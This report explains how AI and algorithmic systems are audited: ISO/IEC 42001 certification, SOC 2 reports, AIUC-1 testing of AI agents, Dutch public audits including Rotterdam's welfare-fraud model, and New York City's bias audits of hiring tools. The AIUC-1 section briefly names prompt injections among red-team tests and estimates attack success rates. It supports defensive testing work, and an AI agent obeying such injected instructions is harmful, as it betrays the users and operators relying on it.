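Certifiers of all kinds of management system must follow ISO/IEC 17021-1, which forbids them to advise a client on building a system that they will certify. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds rules for certifying AI management systems. According to ISO (2025), auditors need specialised knowledge because AI raises particular problems of ethics, data quality, risk and transparency. BSI, the UK's standards body, which also sells certification, says in *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) that certifiers' staff need specific competence criteria because the market is new.

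Competence matters even when the auditor runs no tests. An auditor without statistical training might accept 30 clean pairs of applications as proof that the loan model meets the 1% limit, although that is far too few by the rule of three.

The auditor also has to match the audit to what the client does with AI. *ISO 42001 2023 Customer Guidance* (2025), from ISOQAR, another certifier, requires the audit to identify whether the client is an AI provider, developer or user. The certifier must also confirm that the client's risk assessment covers the whole certified scope. Without that check, a company could assess only the risks of its office chatbot and still obtain a certificate that seemed to cover its medical software.

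National accreditation bodies check the certifiers and can use ISO/IEC 42006 to do so. Some certificates are older than this standard. Anthropic (2025), which develops the Claude models, announced its certificate in January 2025, six months before the standard appeared. Its certifier, Schellman, was already accredited by a US body.

### Reading a certificate

Auditdata (2026), a Danish company that makes software and equipment for hearing clinics, has published its certificate. The table goes through its main entries.

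| Entry on the certificate | What a reader learns | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance with ISO/IEC 42001:2023 | The certifier judged that the management system met the standard | Which faults the auditors found and how the company corrected them |
| Using AI to support the development, operation and improvement of products | The scope includes AI that helps the company to build and run its products | Which AI systems these are, and whether AI features inside the products count |
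| Using AI in consulting and internal processes | The scope extends beyond product work | Which tasks involve AI, and who could be harmed by a mistake |
| Statement of applicability, version 02, 12 March 2026 | The company fixed its choice of controls before the last audit day | Which controls it excluded, and why |
| No permission to label products, processes or services | The certificate is not a product approval | Whether any product works |
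| Last day on site 2 April 2026, decision 9 April, next visit by 9 April 2027 | When the auditors looked, and when they must return | What changes in between |

The scope covers the company's use of AI and does not mention developing models. Suppose one of the company's programs used a model to pick out hearing tests that need a second look. A clinic could not learn from the certificate whether the model missed 1% of those tests or 20%, or whether anyone had measured this. An error rate applies to a particular version of a model doing a particular task on a particular group of patients, and the certificate identifies none of these.

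The statement of applicability would be the most useful document for the clinic because it lists the exclusions. Companies do not have to publish it, so the clinic would have to ask for it.

Other certificates are narrower or harder to interpret. Salesforce's *ISO 42001:2023* names three products: its AI platform, Agentforce and Slack AI. A customer of another Salesforce product can see that the title does not include it. Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) gives the standard and a date but no scope.

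Companies' announcements can also go beyond what the audit covers. Anthropic described its certificate as independent validation of a framework whose elements include rigorous testing "to verify systems behave as intended". An ISO/IEC 42001 audit can support the claim that such a framework exists and that staff follow it. Determining whether the models behave as intended is a separate objective that requires substantive tests.

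### SOC 2 examinations

In the United States, many companies that buy software ask the vendor for a SOC 2 report. Certified public accountants write these reports under the standards of their professional body, the AICPA. The criteria for these reports cover security and, if the vendor chooses, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) describes them as a framework for assessing controls over information systems. *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (O'Bannon, 2026) reports that the AICPA is revising them and will take comments until 15 January 2027.

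A type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a given date. A type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six to twelve months, and lists the auditor's tests and their results, so it gives readers much more evidence than a certificate does. If the bank's accountant examined 25 changes to the loan model and found one without approval, a customer with the type 2 report could read about that change. The ISO certificate would not show how many minor faults, if any, the auditors had found.

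But SOC 2 is also about controls. Even under processing integrity, which concerns whether a system processes data completely and accurately, the accountant examines the vendor's safeguards against errors rather than estimating how often a model is wrong.

### Adding technical tests with AIUC-1

AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that also offers insurance for them. It applies to a specific product. Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Alpharun* (2025) summarises it as quarterly red-teaming with yearly reviews of operational, legal and technical controls. Schellman, which audits companies against AIUC-1 as well as ISO/IEC 42001, lists what the red-teaming looks for:

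- made-up content
- prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that the agent reads
- leaks of data
- unsafe use of tools
- harmful outputs.

In October 2026 the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint offering. According to Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, it pairs a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 certification and includes the quarterly retests. Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reports that the partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. The offering is still a pilot, and the Journal of Accountancy, the AICPA's magazine, expects the full launch in early 2027.

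The tests add direct evidence about behaviour, which neither SOC 2 nor ISO/IEC 42001 provides. If testers send an agent 3,000 independent prompt injections and none succeeds, they can conclude with 95% confidence, by the rule of three, that fewer than about 0.1% of such attacks would succeed against that version. If the agent then faced 50,000 similar attacks in the next quarter, up to about 50 could still succeed. Real attackers would also adapt and repeat whatever worked, so their success rate could exceed 0.1%.

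Quarterly retesting shortens the time a new fault can go unnoticed. If a fault appears at a random moment, the next test is on average about six weeks away, compared with six months under yearly testing. Fieldguide, a software company with an interest in promoting its own AIUC-1 certificate, reasonably argues in *What AIUC-1 certification means for AI in audit* that a year-old pass reveals very little about the agent in use today. But if a vendor changes its agent every week, quarterly testing covers only one of the 13 versions put into service each quarter.

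Attacks also do not measure how well an agent does its job. The accounting firm KPMG obtained an AIUC-1 certificate for aIQ Capture, an agent that interviews the firm's experts by voice and summarises what they know. Testers could find out whether a colleague can trick it into revealing someone else's interview, but the agent might pass every such test and still leave an expert's most important warning out of a summary. A KPMG executive told CFO Dive that certification "doesn't actually eliminate or provide immunity from risks".

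The arrangement also raises a problem of independence. According to Schellman, AIUC helps the client close gaps, then runs the technical tests, and the outside auditor starts work after that. AIUC also wrote the standard and accredits the auditors. The technical tests are not independent, because AIUC tests an agent it has just helped to fix. ISO/IEC 17021-1 bars certifiers from mixing these roles. Schellman stresses that it gives no advice itself, but it does not run the technical tests. AIUC's insurance business could give it a reason to look hard for faults, but only if AIUC bears some of the losses.

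### How much certification is worth

Certification has an advantage over any single test because it examines rules that still apply after the bank retrains the model, when earlier test results no longer do. One such rule is that every new version must be tested before release. An auditor who finds that staff followed this rule for every change she sampled has evidence about how the bank will handle future changes, which she could not get by testing the model.

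Certification is repeatable because every certifier audits against the same clauses. Accreditation offers some protection against the opinion shopping that Lam and colleagues describe, but the client still chooses and pays the certifier. Certificates are less comparable than they look, because each organisation sets its own scope, controls and thresholds.

There is little evidence on what certification costs. Linford & Company's *ISO 42001 AI Management System Certification Services* gives no price, which it says depends on the number and risk of the AI systems, the number of locations and any existing management systems. *Information technology* (2026), from Slovenia's standards body SIST, notes that ISO/IEC 42001 has the same structure as other management standards. A company with a certified information security system can therefore reuse some of its procedures, which should make certification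 cheaper than designing new tests for every model.

The main objection is that an organisation can keep good records about a bad system. For example, the bank might measure its loan model correctly and find that recorded sex affects 4% of recommendations. It documents the result and rates the risk as moderate, and a senior manager accepts that risk. If no law or promise sets a stricter limit, the auditor may find that every procedure worked. She can question the manager's reasoning, but the standard sets no numerical limit to compare with the 4%.

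The IEC (2023) lists "traceability, transparency and reliability" among the benefits of ISO/IEC 42001. An inspection gives good evidence of traceability, because the auditor can follow a decision back to the person who approved it. It gives less evidence of reliability, showing at most that the organisation has a way of noticing failures. A customer or regulator who needs to know how often the system fails should ask for the test results supporting the certificate, and for the system version and test cases they cover. A certificate does not replace the conformity assessment that the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems.

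## Dutch public auditors and government algorithms

A court of audit is a public body that checks how a government spends money and carries out its policies, and reports to elected representatives. Unlike a company with its certifier, a ministry cannot replace the national court of audit with a more lenient one. The Netherlands has a national court and several municipal ones, and courts at both levels have examined algorithms. In Rotterdam, journalists later tested a model that the city's court had criticised, so their results can be compared with the court's findings.

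### Nine algorithms and one framework

The Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) examined nine algorithms at nine organisations to find out whether the organisations used them responsibly. To answer this, the auditors asked whether the organisations' controls were effective enough to manage the risks and whether the algorithms met the Court's framework. The full report is *Algoritmes getoetst* (2022), and *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) summarises it in English.

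The Court had published the framework a year earlier, in *Understanding algorithms* (2021). It developed its own, in consultation with government organisations, because the government had no set of basic requirements for algorithms. The framework links each risk to a question, and has five parts:

- **Governance and accountability** has eight questions, such as whether the organisation has recorded its agreements with outside suppliers.
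- **Model and data** has 24. One is whether anyone compares the input with the output, to make sure that no cases have dropped out along the way.
- **Privacy** has 15, including whether the organisation has carried out a data protection impact assessment where it needs one.
- **IT controls** covers such matters as whether employees lose access to the algorithm when they leave.
- **Ethics** has no questions of its own. The Court linked four principles (human autonomy, preventing harm, fairness, and explainability and transparency) to questions in the other parts.

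In choosing the nine algorithms, the auditors looked for a large effect on people or businesses, a high risk of misuse, and a mix of policy areas and technical designs. Because they sought out risky cases, the Court warns against generalizing the result to the whole government.

Every algorithm also had to be in use. This requirement excluded the best-known Dutch failure, a model that the benefits department had used until July 2020 to select applications for manual checks. The data protection authority had found the model's use of nationality discriminatory.

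| Organisation | What the algorithm does | Design | Met the framework? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving licence authority (CBR) | Helps assess medical fitness to drive | Decision tree | Yes |
| Fine collection agency (CJIB) | Links number plates to names and addresses | Data exchange | Yes |
| Inlichtingenbureau, a data service for municipalities | Sends signals for checks on welfare payments | Data exchange | Yes |
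| Netherlands Enterprise Agency | Rates the risk of applications for COVID-19 business support | Risk classification | No, mainly IT controls |
| Benefits department | Helps assess housing benefit applications | Decision tree | No, mainly IT controls |
| Social Insurance Bank | Helps assess state pension applications | Decision tree | No, mainly IT controls |
| Police | Forecasts where and when incidents are likely | Learning model | No, several parts |
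| Directorate-General for Migration | Searches for earlier registrations of foreign nationals | Search function | No, several parts |
| National Office for Identity Data | Checks the quality of passport photos | Image recognition | No, several parts |

Three of the nine therefore met all the basic requirements. All three were technically simple, and both of the complex algorithms failed.

### How the auditors reached a rating

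Each organisation explained how it limited each risk in the framework and supplied supporting documents. The auditors read the documents, interviewed staff and noted what they observed during the interviews. At least two auditors made a first assessment, and the organisation could then respond and send more evidence. The audit team discussed all nine algorithms together to keep the ratings consistent.

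The ratings followed three steps:

1. The auditors rated each control as effective, partly effective or ineffective.
2. They rated the remaining risk as low, medium or high. An ineffective control meant a high risk, unless the context or another safeguard reduced it.
3. The algorithm failed if the remaining risk was high on one or more of the main elements, such as monitoring, bias in the model or control of access.

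An algorithm could therefore fail because of one serious weakness. The pension algorithm failed mainly because the Social Insurance Bank could not show that only authorised employees could use or change it. The police algorithm failed for several reasons, including that the police did not check its crime forecasts for bias. The headline result counts both as failures, although the possible harm differs a great deal.

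The auditors studied the COVID-19 support scheme in more depth, interviewing staff at the agency and at the Ministry of Economic Affairs. The model could approve low-risk applications automatically, and the business would receive its money within five days, but only an official could refuse an application. The agency had not analysed the differences between what businesses applied for and what they received, so nobody could tell whether it was granting and refusing the right applications.

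The organisations gave the auditors access to the models they used, and the auditors could usually follow in outline how these worked. The Court does not report running cases through any of the models. The audit used inquiry, observation and inspection of documents, but not re-performance, which the PCAOB ranks as the strongest type of evidence. The Court mostly limited its conclusions to what this evidence could support. For example, most of the organisations did not check for bias, and the Court concluded only that it could not rule bias out.

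### Traffic fines and passport photos

The fine collection agency, which passed the audit, has to send each traffic fine to the right person. Its algorithm uses the number plate to look up the name and address in data from the vehicle authority. The auditors found a written agreement on the quality of the vehicle authority's service, and saw that the agency regularly monitored availability, performance and disruptions. It also had good controls over access, changes and backups.

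This is good evidence that somebody would notice if the data stopped arriving, but it does not show how many fines go to the wrong person. To estimate that, an auditor could draw 300 fines at random and trace the owner of each vehicle independently. If all 300 were correct, the auditor could use the rule of three to infer an error rate below about 1%, which could still mean 10,000 misdirected fines per million. Still, inspection is more convincing here than it would be for a learned model, because the auditor can read the rule that connects a plate to an address.

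The National Office for Identity Data, which failed the audit, uses image recognition to check whether passport photos are good enough. It had outsourced the algorithm's development and management under a contract that did not clearly specify how the algorithm should work. The office did not know which features of a photo the algorithm used and could not check whether the algorithm still worked properly. It had not carried out a data protection impact assessment either. The Court warned that the algorithm might reject photos of people of some nationalities more often than others.

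A black-box test might have answered that question without the supplier's help. The office could collect several hundred photos of people with different skin tones, all meeting the official rules, and compare how often the algorithm rejects each group's photos. The auditors do not report trying this. Their evidence supports the conclusion that the office could not have noticed discrimination, but does not establish whether any occurred.

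Public auditors already had guidance on going beyond inspection. In 2020, the national audit institutions of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom had published a joint white paper, *Auditing machine learning algorithms*. The paper lists risks and audit questions about project management, data, model development and the model's use. A spreadsheet turns this list into a checklist that auditors can use to plan interviews and document requests. The white paper also covers more technical work, such as reviewing code and reproducing a model's results. An auditor who only fills in the checklist is still doing an inspection, even if many of the questions are about the model.

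After six organisations failed the 2022 audit, the state secretary for digitalisation asked their information and privacy officers whether the organisations could responsibly keep using their algorithms while they fixed the faults. The answers reassured her, but the officers worked for those same organisations and had not necessarily run the missing tests. Several organisations disputed the Court's conclusions. The Court called the replies from the police and the migration directorate worrying, and pointed out that it had taken its criteria from existing laws and standards.

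### Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model on paper

From 2017, Rotterdam used a machine-learning model to help decide which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate. The consulting firm Accenture helped build it. The model gave each person a score between 0 and 1, and the city called in those with the highest scores, on average about 1,000 a year. Some only had to show documents such as bank statements, but others had investigators in their homes. An investigation could end in lower benefits or a demand for repayment.

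The city's internal auditors examined the model first. *Vragen van de leden Bouchallikh en Bromet* (Bouchallikh, Bromet and Knops, 2021), a set of parliamentary questions with the government's answers, gives the city's account of the auditors' findings. The developers had thought carefully about preventing bias: the inputs contained no protected characteristics such as nationality, the data was pseudonymised, and staff screened the output to avoid unnecessary investigations. None of these measures deals with proxies, which are inputs, such as fluency in Dutch, that can stand in for a protected characteristic.

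In its 2021 report *Gekleurde technologie*, Rotterdam's municipal court of audit, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, concluded that low literacy could act as a proxy and lead to biased outcomes, and that the city had not done enough to prevent this. Most of its other findings concerned governance. Rotterdam had no complete list of its algorithms, had nobody with overall responsibility for them, and had not evaluated whether they worked better than older methods. The court could not trace how the city had made its ethical choices for the welfare model, and recipients could not find out what part the model had played in their selection. The city accepted all six of the court's recommendations.

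The court identified a plausible way that discrimination could occur but gave no measure of its extent. That year, city councillor Richard Moti could still insist that there was "no bias in both the input and output".

### How the journalists tested it

Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom, and the magazine Wired spent nearly two years on freedom-of-information requests and negotiations to obtain the model. Of the dozens of cities they contacted, only Rotterdam handed over the trained model and the code used to build it. The city refused to release the training data on privacy grounds and sent charts of each variable instead. It accidentally disclosed the individual records, without names or addresses, in the source code of those charts.

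The model combined 500 decision trees. Each tree sorted people through a series of yes-or-no questions and assigned each person a value. The model added these values and scaled the total to produce the score. It used 315 variables, including age, gender, the length of a person's last relationship and caseworkers' comments on appearance.

The journalists used two tests. Following the city's own practice, they treated the top 10% of scores in the training data as high risk. Write *d* = 1 for a person in that group, and let *G* be 1 or 0 depending on whether she has some characteristic, such as being a parent. The first test, statistical parity, compares the groups as they are:

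P(*d* = 1 | *G* = 1) = P(*d* = 1 | *G* = 0)

Because a gap can come from other differences between the groups, such as income in the bank's case, the second test, controlled statistical parity, holds the other characteristics, *C*, fixed:

P(*d* = 1 | *G* = 1, *C* = *c*) = P(*d* = 1 | *G* = 0, *C* = *c*)

To test the effect of gender, the journalists made two copies of the training data, which held records on 12,707 people. They set everyone to male in one copy and to female in the other, then scored both. The bank's auditor used the same method when she switched the recorded sex in 300 loan applications. Some variables had to change together. For example, a person with two children must also be recorded as a parent. The journalists found more than 130 such rules in the code and the data.

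They also repeated the tests on artificial records that resembled the training data, in case the model produced different outputs for the people whose data it was trained on. The results were mostly similar.

### What they found

Language had one of the largest effects. People who had not passed the city's Dutch language requirement were almost twice as likely to end up in the high-risk group as those who had. When the journalists changed only this variable, people who had not passed were still more than 1.5 times as likely to end up there. About 20 variables measured language in some way, and changing all the measures of Dutch proficiency from good to poor made a person 2.22 times as likely to be flagged.

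The two tests gave different results for parents. Almost 17% of parents were in the high-risk group, compared with 10% of everyone in the data. But when the journalists changed the data so that everyone had one child, and left everything else the same, the share of people in the high-risk group rose only to about 11%. Most of the gap therefore came from other characteristics that parents tended to share, such as having been in a relationship.

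Controlling for other characteristics made the gender difference larger. Women's average score was 0.01 higher than men's in the original data and almost 0.02 higher when only gender changed, because other characteristics in the women's records partly offset the penalty. Women were about 1.25 times as likely as men to be in the high-risk group.

Age had the largest effect on the score. Changing it alone could raise the average from 0.45 to 0.559, with young people scoring highest. The model learned this pattern from training data that included only 52 people under 27, whereas a representative set would have included about 880.

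The journalists then changed several characteristics at once and found that a migrant mother was more than five times as likely to be flagged as a single Dutch man. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), a reprint of Wired's article, follows a typical 30-year-old man who starts in place 16,815 on a list of 30,000, where a higher place means a higher risk. Changing him to a woman adds 4,542 places, having two children adds 2,134, the end of a long relationship adds 3,267 and trouble paying bills adds 1,959. The result is place 28,717, beyond the 27,000 at which an investigation became likely. These places are approximate, because the journalists simulated the other people's scores from an average and a spread supplied by the city.

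These results have other limits. The journalists tested the version used in 2020 and 2021, and the city retrained the model every year. Some of their hypothetical people may also have had combinations of characteristics that hardly exist in real life. Most importantly, the journalists did not know who in the data had broken the rules, so they could show that the model flagged one group more often, but not whether it was wrong about that group more often. The city had this information and refused to release it, so a court of audit with access to the city's records would have been better placed to find out.

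Rotterdam accepted the overall findings and confirmed that its own tests had produced similar results. It had changed the selection of variables four times before suspending the model in 2021, and it now considered the language variables an unacceptable proxy for migrant background. It told the journalists that no such model could be completely free of bias. The city was still working on a replacement at the time, but its entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, *Re-examining benefit recipients*, reports that it has since given up, as it could not rule out that the inputs would reveal people's origin.

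### Which findings needed the model

An inspector could have learned a lot without running the model. The model's list of variables included language skills, gender and age. In its internal evaluation, the city found the model only 50% more accurate than random selection. In a random sample, about 21% of recipients had broken a rule, sometimes by mistake. If the evaluation meant that each investigation was 50% more likely to find a broken rule, about 32 of every 100 people investigated using the model would have broken one, and the other 68 would have done nothing wrong. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the results for the journalists, called the model "essentially random guessing", which is a little harsh given this estimate.

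Someone reading the code could also have found that the model ignored the content of certain caseworker comments. It recorded any comment as 1 and a blank field as 0, so "shows desire to achieve results" counted the same as "shows no desire to achieve results". The code included a script to test whether the model flagged some groups too often. The city said it had never run that script, although it had run similar tests.

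But unless the city had already measured them, no document could have given the 2.22 for language, the effect of parenthood separate from the circumstances that accompany it, or the hidden part of the gender penalty. An inspector could not have worked out the combined effects by reading the trees either. A change in one answer sends a person down different branches in many of the 500 trees, so being male could raise one person's score and lower another's. The journalists had to score the records to measure these effects.

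The register entry shows why an auditor should check documents against the model. Its machine-translated English text, last changed in July 2024, states that the algorithm did not process information such as age or health status, but age was the most important variable in the version of the algorithm that the journalists tested.

The tests could not have shown who was responsible for the model or why nobody had recorded the ethical choices. The Rotterdam court established both, and the city needed those findings to prevent another failure. Neither approach determines which variables a city may use. Algorithm Audit, a Dutch organisation that gives non-binding ethical advice, has considered this question for variables including the number of children and a "professional appearance".

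### Public audits since then

Rotterdam's court of audit returned to the subject at the city council's request. Its second report, *Kleur bekennen*, was much milder than the first, according to Gemeente.nu's *Gemeenten worstelen met ethische risico's AI deel 2*. The city has since revised its rules for AI, citing the court's recommendations, the EU's AI Act and its own experience.

After examining individual algorithms, the Netherlands Court of Audit conducted a broad survey of government AI use. DutchNews.nl (2024) reports that the Court found 70 government departments and agencies using AI. Most of the systems were classed as "minimal risk", though the Court warned that even these could threaten privacy. A survey like this can help auditors decide which systems to examine, but it does not measure how well any of them work.

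Rekenkamer Utrecht, the city's court of audit, carried out a more recent audit. Its *Onderzoeksplan algoritmes* (2025) named the same five aspects as the national framework. The court published its conclusions in December 2025. Its *Publiekssamenvatting rekenkamerrapport 'Verantwoord omgaan met algoritmes'* (2025) reports that the city has rules for the responsible use of algorithms but that employees do not always follow them. It is therefore not always clear whether the city does enough to reduce the risks.

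Rekenkamer Utrecht's *Rapport 'Verantwoord omgaan met algoritmes'* (2025) gives three causes. Staff apply the internal guidelines inconsistently, they often fail to follow up and monitor risks, and the city council receives only general information. The court of audit recommends a better public register, more central control, less optional ethical assessments, and proper training. These findings concern governance and do not include error rates or measured differences between groups of residents.

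Public auditors outside the Netherlands have also examined how governments handle AI. The New York State Comptroller, for example, examined the enforcement of New York City's law on hiring tools. Some public bodies, however, have never tested their models for bias. CNAF, the French social security agency, confirmed to Lighthouse Reports that it had not. By then, Lighthouse Reports had investigated welfare-fraud algorithms in five European countries.

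## Bias audits of hiring tools under New York City's Local Law 144

New York City was the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial algorithms, according to *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024). Under Local Law 144, an employer that uses certain automated hiring tools must hire an independent auditor every year and publish the results. The audit is almost entirely a substantive test, in which the auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. The law does not require the auditor to inspect how anyone manages the tool, which is the main focus of ISO/IEC 42001 certification.

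### What employers must do

The City Council passed *Local Law 144* (2021) in November 2021. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection wrote the detailed rules and began to enforce them in July 2023. An employer or employment agency that uses a covered tool to screen job candidates, or employees seeking promotion, has three duties:

- **Audit:** An independent auditor must have tested the tool for disparate impact within the past year. A hiring practice has a disparate impact if it puts one group at a disadvantage, whether or not anyone intended this.
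- **Publication:** The employer must post a summary of the results on its website before it uses the tool, along with the date on which it first used the tool.
- **Notice:** At least ten business days before using the tool, the employer must tell candidates who live in the city that it will do so, and which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess.

Candidates may ask for a different selection process, but the department's rules do not require the employer to offer one. A first violation costs up to $500, and later ones cost between $500 and $1,500. Each day of unlawful use counts as a new violation, and Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year.

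The auditor cannot have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool. During the audit, she cannot work for the employer or the vendor, or have a financial interest in either. But the employer hires her, so the rules do not prevent the opinion shopping that Lam and colleagues describe.

### Who decides whether a tool is covered

The law applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) limits that phrase to cases where the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way, for example by a recruiter.

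The employer judges whether its own hiring process fits this description. Suppose two companies buy the same tool for scoring résumés. At the first, the score counts for 40% of the decision to invite someone to an interview, and a written test and a recruiter's opinion count for 30% each, so the law applies. At the second, the test counts for 40% and the score for 30%, so the law applies only if the company uses the score to overrule the other results. An applicant cannot see these weights, and so cannot tell whether the second company is exempt or is ignoring the law.

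### The impact ratio

For a tool that selects or rejects people, the auditor first calculates each group's selection rate, which is the number selected divided by the number who applied. She then compares each group with the one that did best:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

In an example from *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, so the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, and the women's impact ratio is 0.4/0.5 = 0.80. The auditor must calculate impact ratios for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, such as Asian women. With two sexes and seven racial or ethnic categories, a full audit contains 23 ratios.

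A tool with an impact ratio of 1 for every group satisfies statistical parity but may still discriminate. Suppose the women who apply for a job are better qualified on average than the men, and the tool marks them down for being women. The two effects could cancel out and leave a ratio of 1. The swap test from the bank example would expose the penalty, but Local Law 144 does not require that test. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, recommend adding such tests. Both work for Eticas.ai, which sells software for these audits.

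The calculation comes from 1978 US federal guidelines, which include the four-fifths rule. Federal agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate (an impact ratio below 0.8) as evidence of adverse impact. This is a rule of thumb and does not settle whether an employer has broken the law. Federal agencies may also give it less weight now. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*, reports that a June 2026 federal memo argued that enforcement against disparate impact contradicts Title VII, the main federal law on job discrimination.

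Local Law 144 adopts the calculation without the 0.8 threshold or any other pass mark. According to the *DCWP AEDT FAQ*, the law does not require employers to act on the results, although other laws against discrimination still apply. The department's rule includes an invented audit of a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit", in which Asian women have an impact ratio of 0.33 and white men 0.47. The employer could publish these figures and keep using the tool without violating Local Law 144.

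A bias audit that only reports ratios is closer to what Brundage and colleagues call an evaluation, because no minimum has been set for the ratios. Some auditors supply their own criteria, as BABL AI does in its criterion audits. The law itself sets criteria only for the employer's conduct, such as whether it posted the summary of the audit results.

### Small groups

One person can change a small group's ratio a great deal. In another of the department's invented audits, a tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women and 215 of 412 white men, which gives a ratio of 0.79. If the tool had selected one more of these women, the ratio would have been 0.90.

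The rule lets the auditor omit the impact ratio of any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, such as these 17 women. She must still publish the group's size and selection rate and explain the omission. Wright and colleagues found that auditors had omitted 20% of the ratios for this reason, mostly those of Indigenous groups. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino want the city to abolish the exemption because it hides people whom the law is meant to protect. Their objection is reasonable, but a ratio based on 17 people, published on its own, could overstate or understate the disparity. Auditors could instead publish every ratio with a margin of error.

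Impact ratios for larger groups also need a confidence interval. In the example with 100 men and 100 women, a standard calculation gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.59 to 1.09 for the women's impact ratio. The data are therefore compatible with a tool that strongly favours men and with one that slightly favours women. The rule does not require auditors to report confidence intervals.

### The median score

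Many tools score applicants and leave the employer to set the passing score. For these tools, the auditor finds the median score of the whole sample and calculates each group's "scoring rate", the share of its members who score above the median. The impact ratio is then calculated from scoring rates instead of selection rates.

Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) object in *Local Law 144* that using the median tests the tool at only one cut-off. They worked for Holistic AI, one of the busiest auditors under the law, and were commenting on a draft of the rule, but the final version kept the median. In one of their examples, two groups both have an average score of 50, but group A's scores lie closer together. Half of each group scores above 50, so the impact ratio is 1. With standard deviations of, say, 6 for group A and 14 for group B, an employer that interviews only people who score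 above 60 would invite about 5% of group A and 24% of group B, which gives group A a ratio of 0.20.

They propose two measures that cover all cut-offs. Write *r*(*p*) for a group's impact ratio when the employer rejects the lowest-scoring share *p* of all applicants. The city's measure is *r*(0.5). The first alternative is the average ratio over every possible cut-off:

∫₀¹ *r*(*p*) d*p*

The second measure is the share of cut-offs at which *r*(*p*) is at least 0.8. Either measure can be weighted toward the cut-offs employers are likely to use.

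Filippi and colleagues also examined real scores for 77,460 candidates from a recruitment company that had trained ten models. The company selected people who scored at least 50 out of 100, which was not necessarily the median. For each model, the researchers compared results at the company's cut-off and at the median, once by gender and once by ethnicity, which made 20 comparisons. In three of them, a group's impact ratio was below 0.8 only at the company's cut-off, and in a fourth, only at the median.

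One of the three hidden cases is trivial, with a ratio of 0.800 at the median and 0.786 at the company's cut-off. The other two are more serious and both concern people of two or more ethnicities, whose ratio fell from 0.85 to 0.75 under one model and from 0.88 to 0.78 under another. The median was a fair guide in most of the comparisons, but this company's cut-off was close to the median, and an employer that interviews only the top 5% could see much larger differences.

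The simplest solution is to test the cut-off the employer uses. Filippi and colleagues agree that this is better when the cut-off is known, and recommend their own measures when it is not.

### Applicants of unknown sex or race

Many applicants do not state their sex or race. The auditor leaves them out of the ratios and reports only how many there were. If 40 applicants of unrecorded sex joined the 100 men and 100 women, and the tool selected 10 of the 40, the ratio between men and women would stay the same, though it might change if the sex of those 40 were known.

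| Who the 40 applicants are | Men selected | Women selected | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown, so the auditor leaves them out | 50 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.80 |
| All women | 50 of 100 | 50 of 140 | 0.71 |
| All men | 60 of 140 | 40 of 100 | 0.93 |
| The 10 selected are men, the other 30 women | 60 of 110 | 40 of 130 | 0.56 |
| The 10 selected are women, the other 30 men | 50 of 130 | 50 of 110 | 1.00 (the men's ratio is 0.85) |

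The published figure of 0.80 is compatible with anything from a large disadvantage for women to a small one for men. If one applicant in six always left the question blank, this range would be just as wide with 24,000 applicants as with 240. To narrow it, the auditor would have to learn something about the people who did not answer, for example through a follow-up survey.

The employer has to disclose in the published summary that there were 40 such applicants, but not that the tool selected 10 of them, so someone who reads only the summary cannot reproduce most of this table.

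### Searching for the audits

The city keeps no public register of bias audits, so researchers have had to search employers' websites. In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues asked 155 students to look for audit reports and notices from 391 employers. The students searched as a job seeker might, for up to 30 minutes per employer. The researchers checked what they found and emailed the employers, which produced two more reports. In total, 18 employers had posted an audit report and 13 had posted a notice. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted a report.

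These figures do not describe New York employers in general, because most of the sample came from a list of companies that hire Cornell University graduates. The list also included employers the researchers already knew had posted audits, so the share elsewhere may be lower than 5%.

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. An employer may have no visible report because it does not use a hiring tool, has decided that its tool is not covered, or is still looking for an auditor. It may also have paid for an audit and withheld the result, or posted the report where nobody could find it. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", meaning that an outsider cannot interpret a missing report because only the employer knows whether it needs one. Of the 26 employers that replied to their emails, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. One company said it used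 such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City.

Gerchick and colleagues, six researchers from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and several universities, searched for longer, spending hundreds of hours over about 18 months. They looked through careers pages, job advertisements, privacy policies and auditors' websites, used search engines, and compared their list with those of other researchers. When they found one report on an auditor's website, they looked there for others. By early November 2024 they had found 44 reports, posted by 31 organisations and containing 116 audits, counting each combination of a tool and a job as a separate audit. They found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the 500 largest US companies by revenue.

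Employers and auditors often posted a new audit at the same web address as the old one, which erased the old report. The team dropped one report from the study because it was taken down before they had finished checking their data. They found a later audit for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, although an employer that still uses a tool needs a new audit every year.

### Where the data came from

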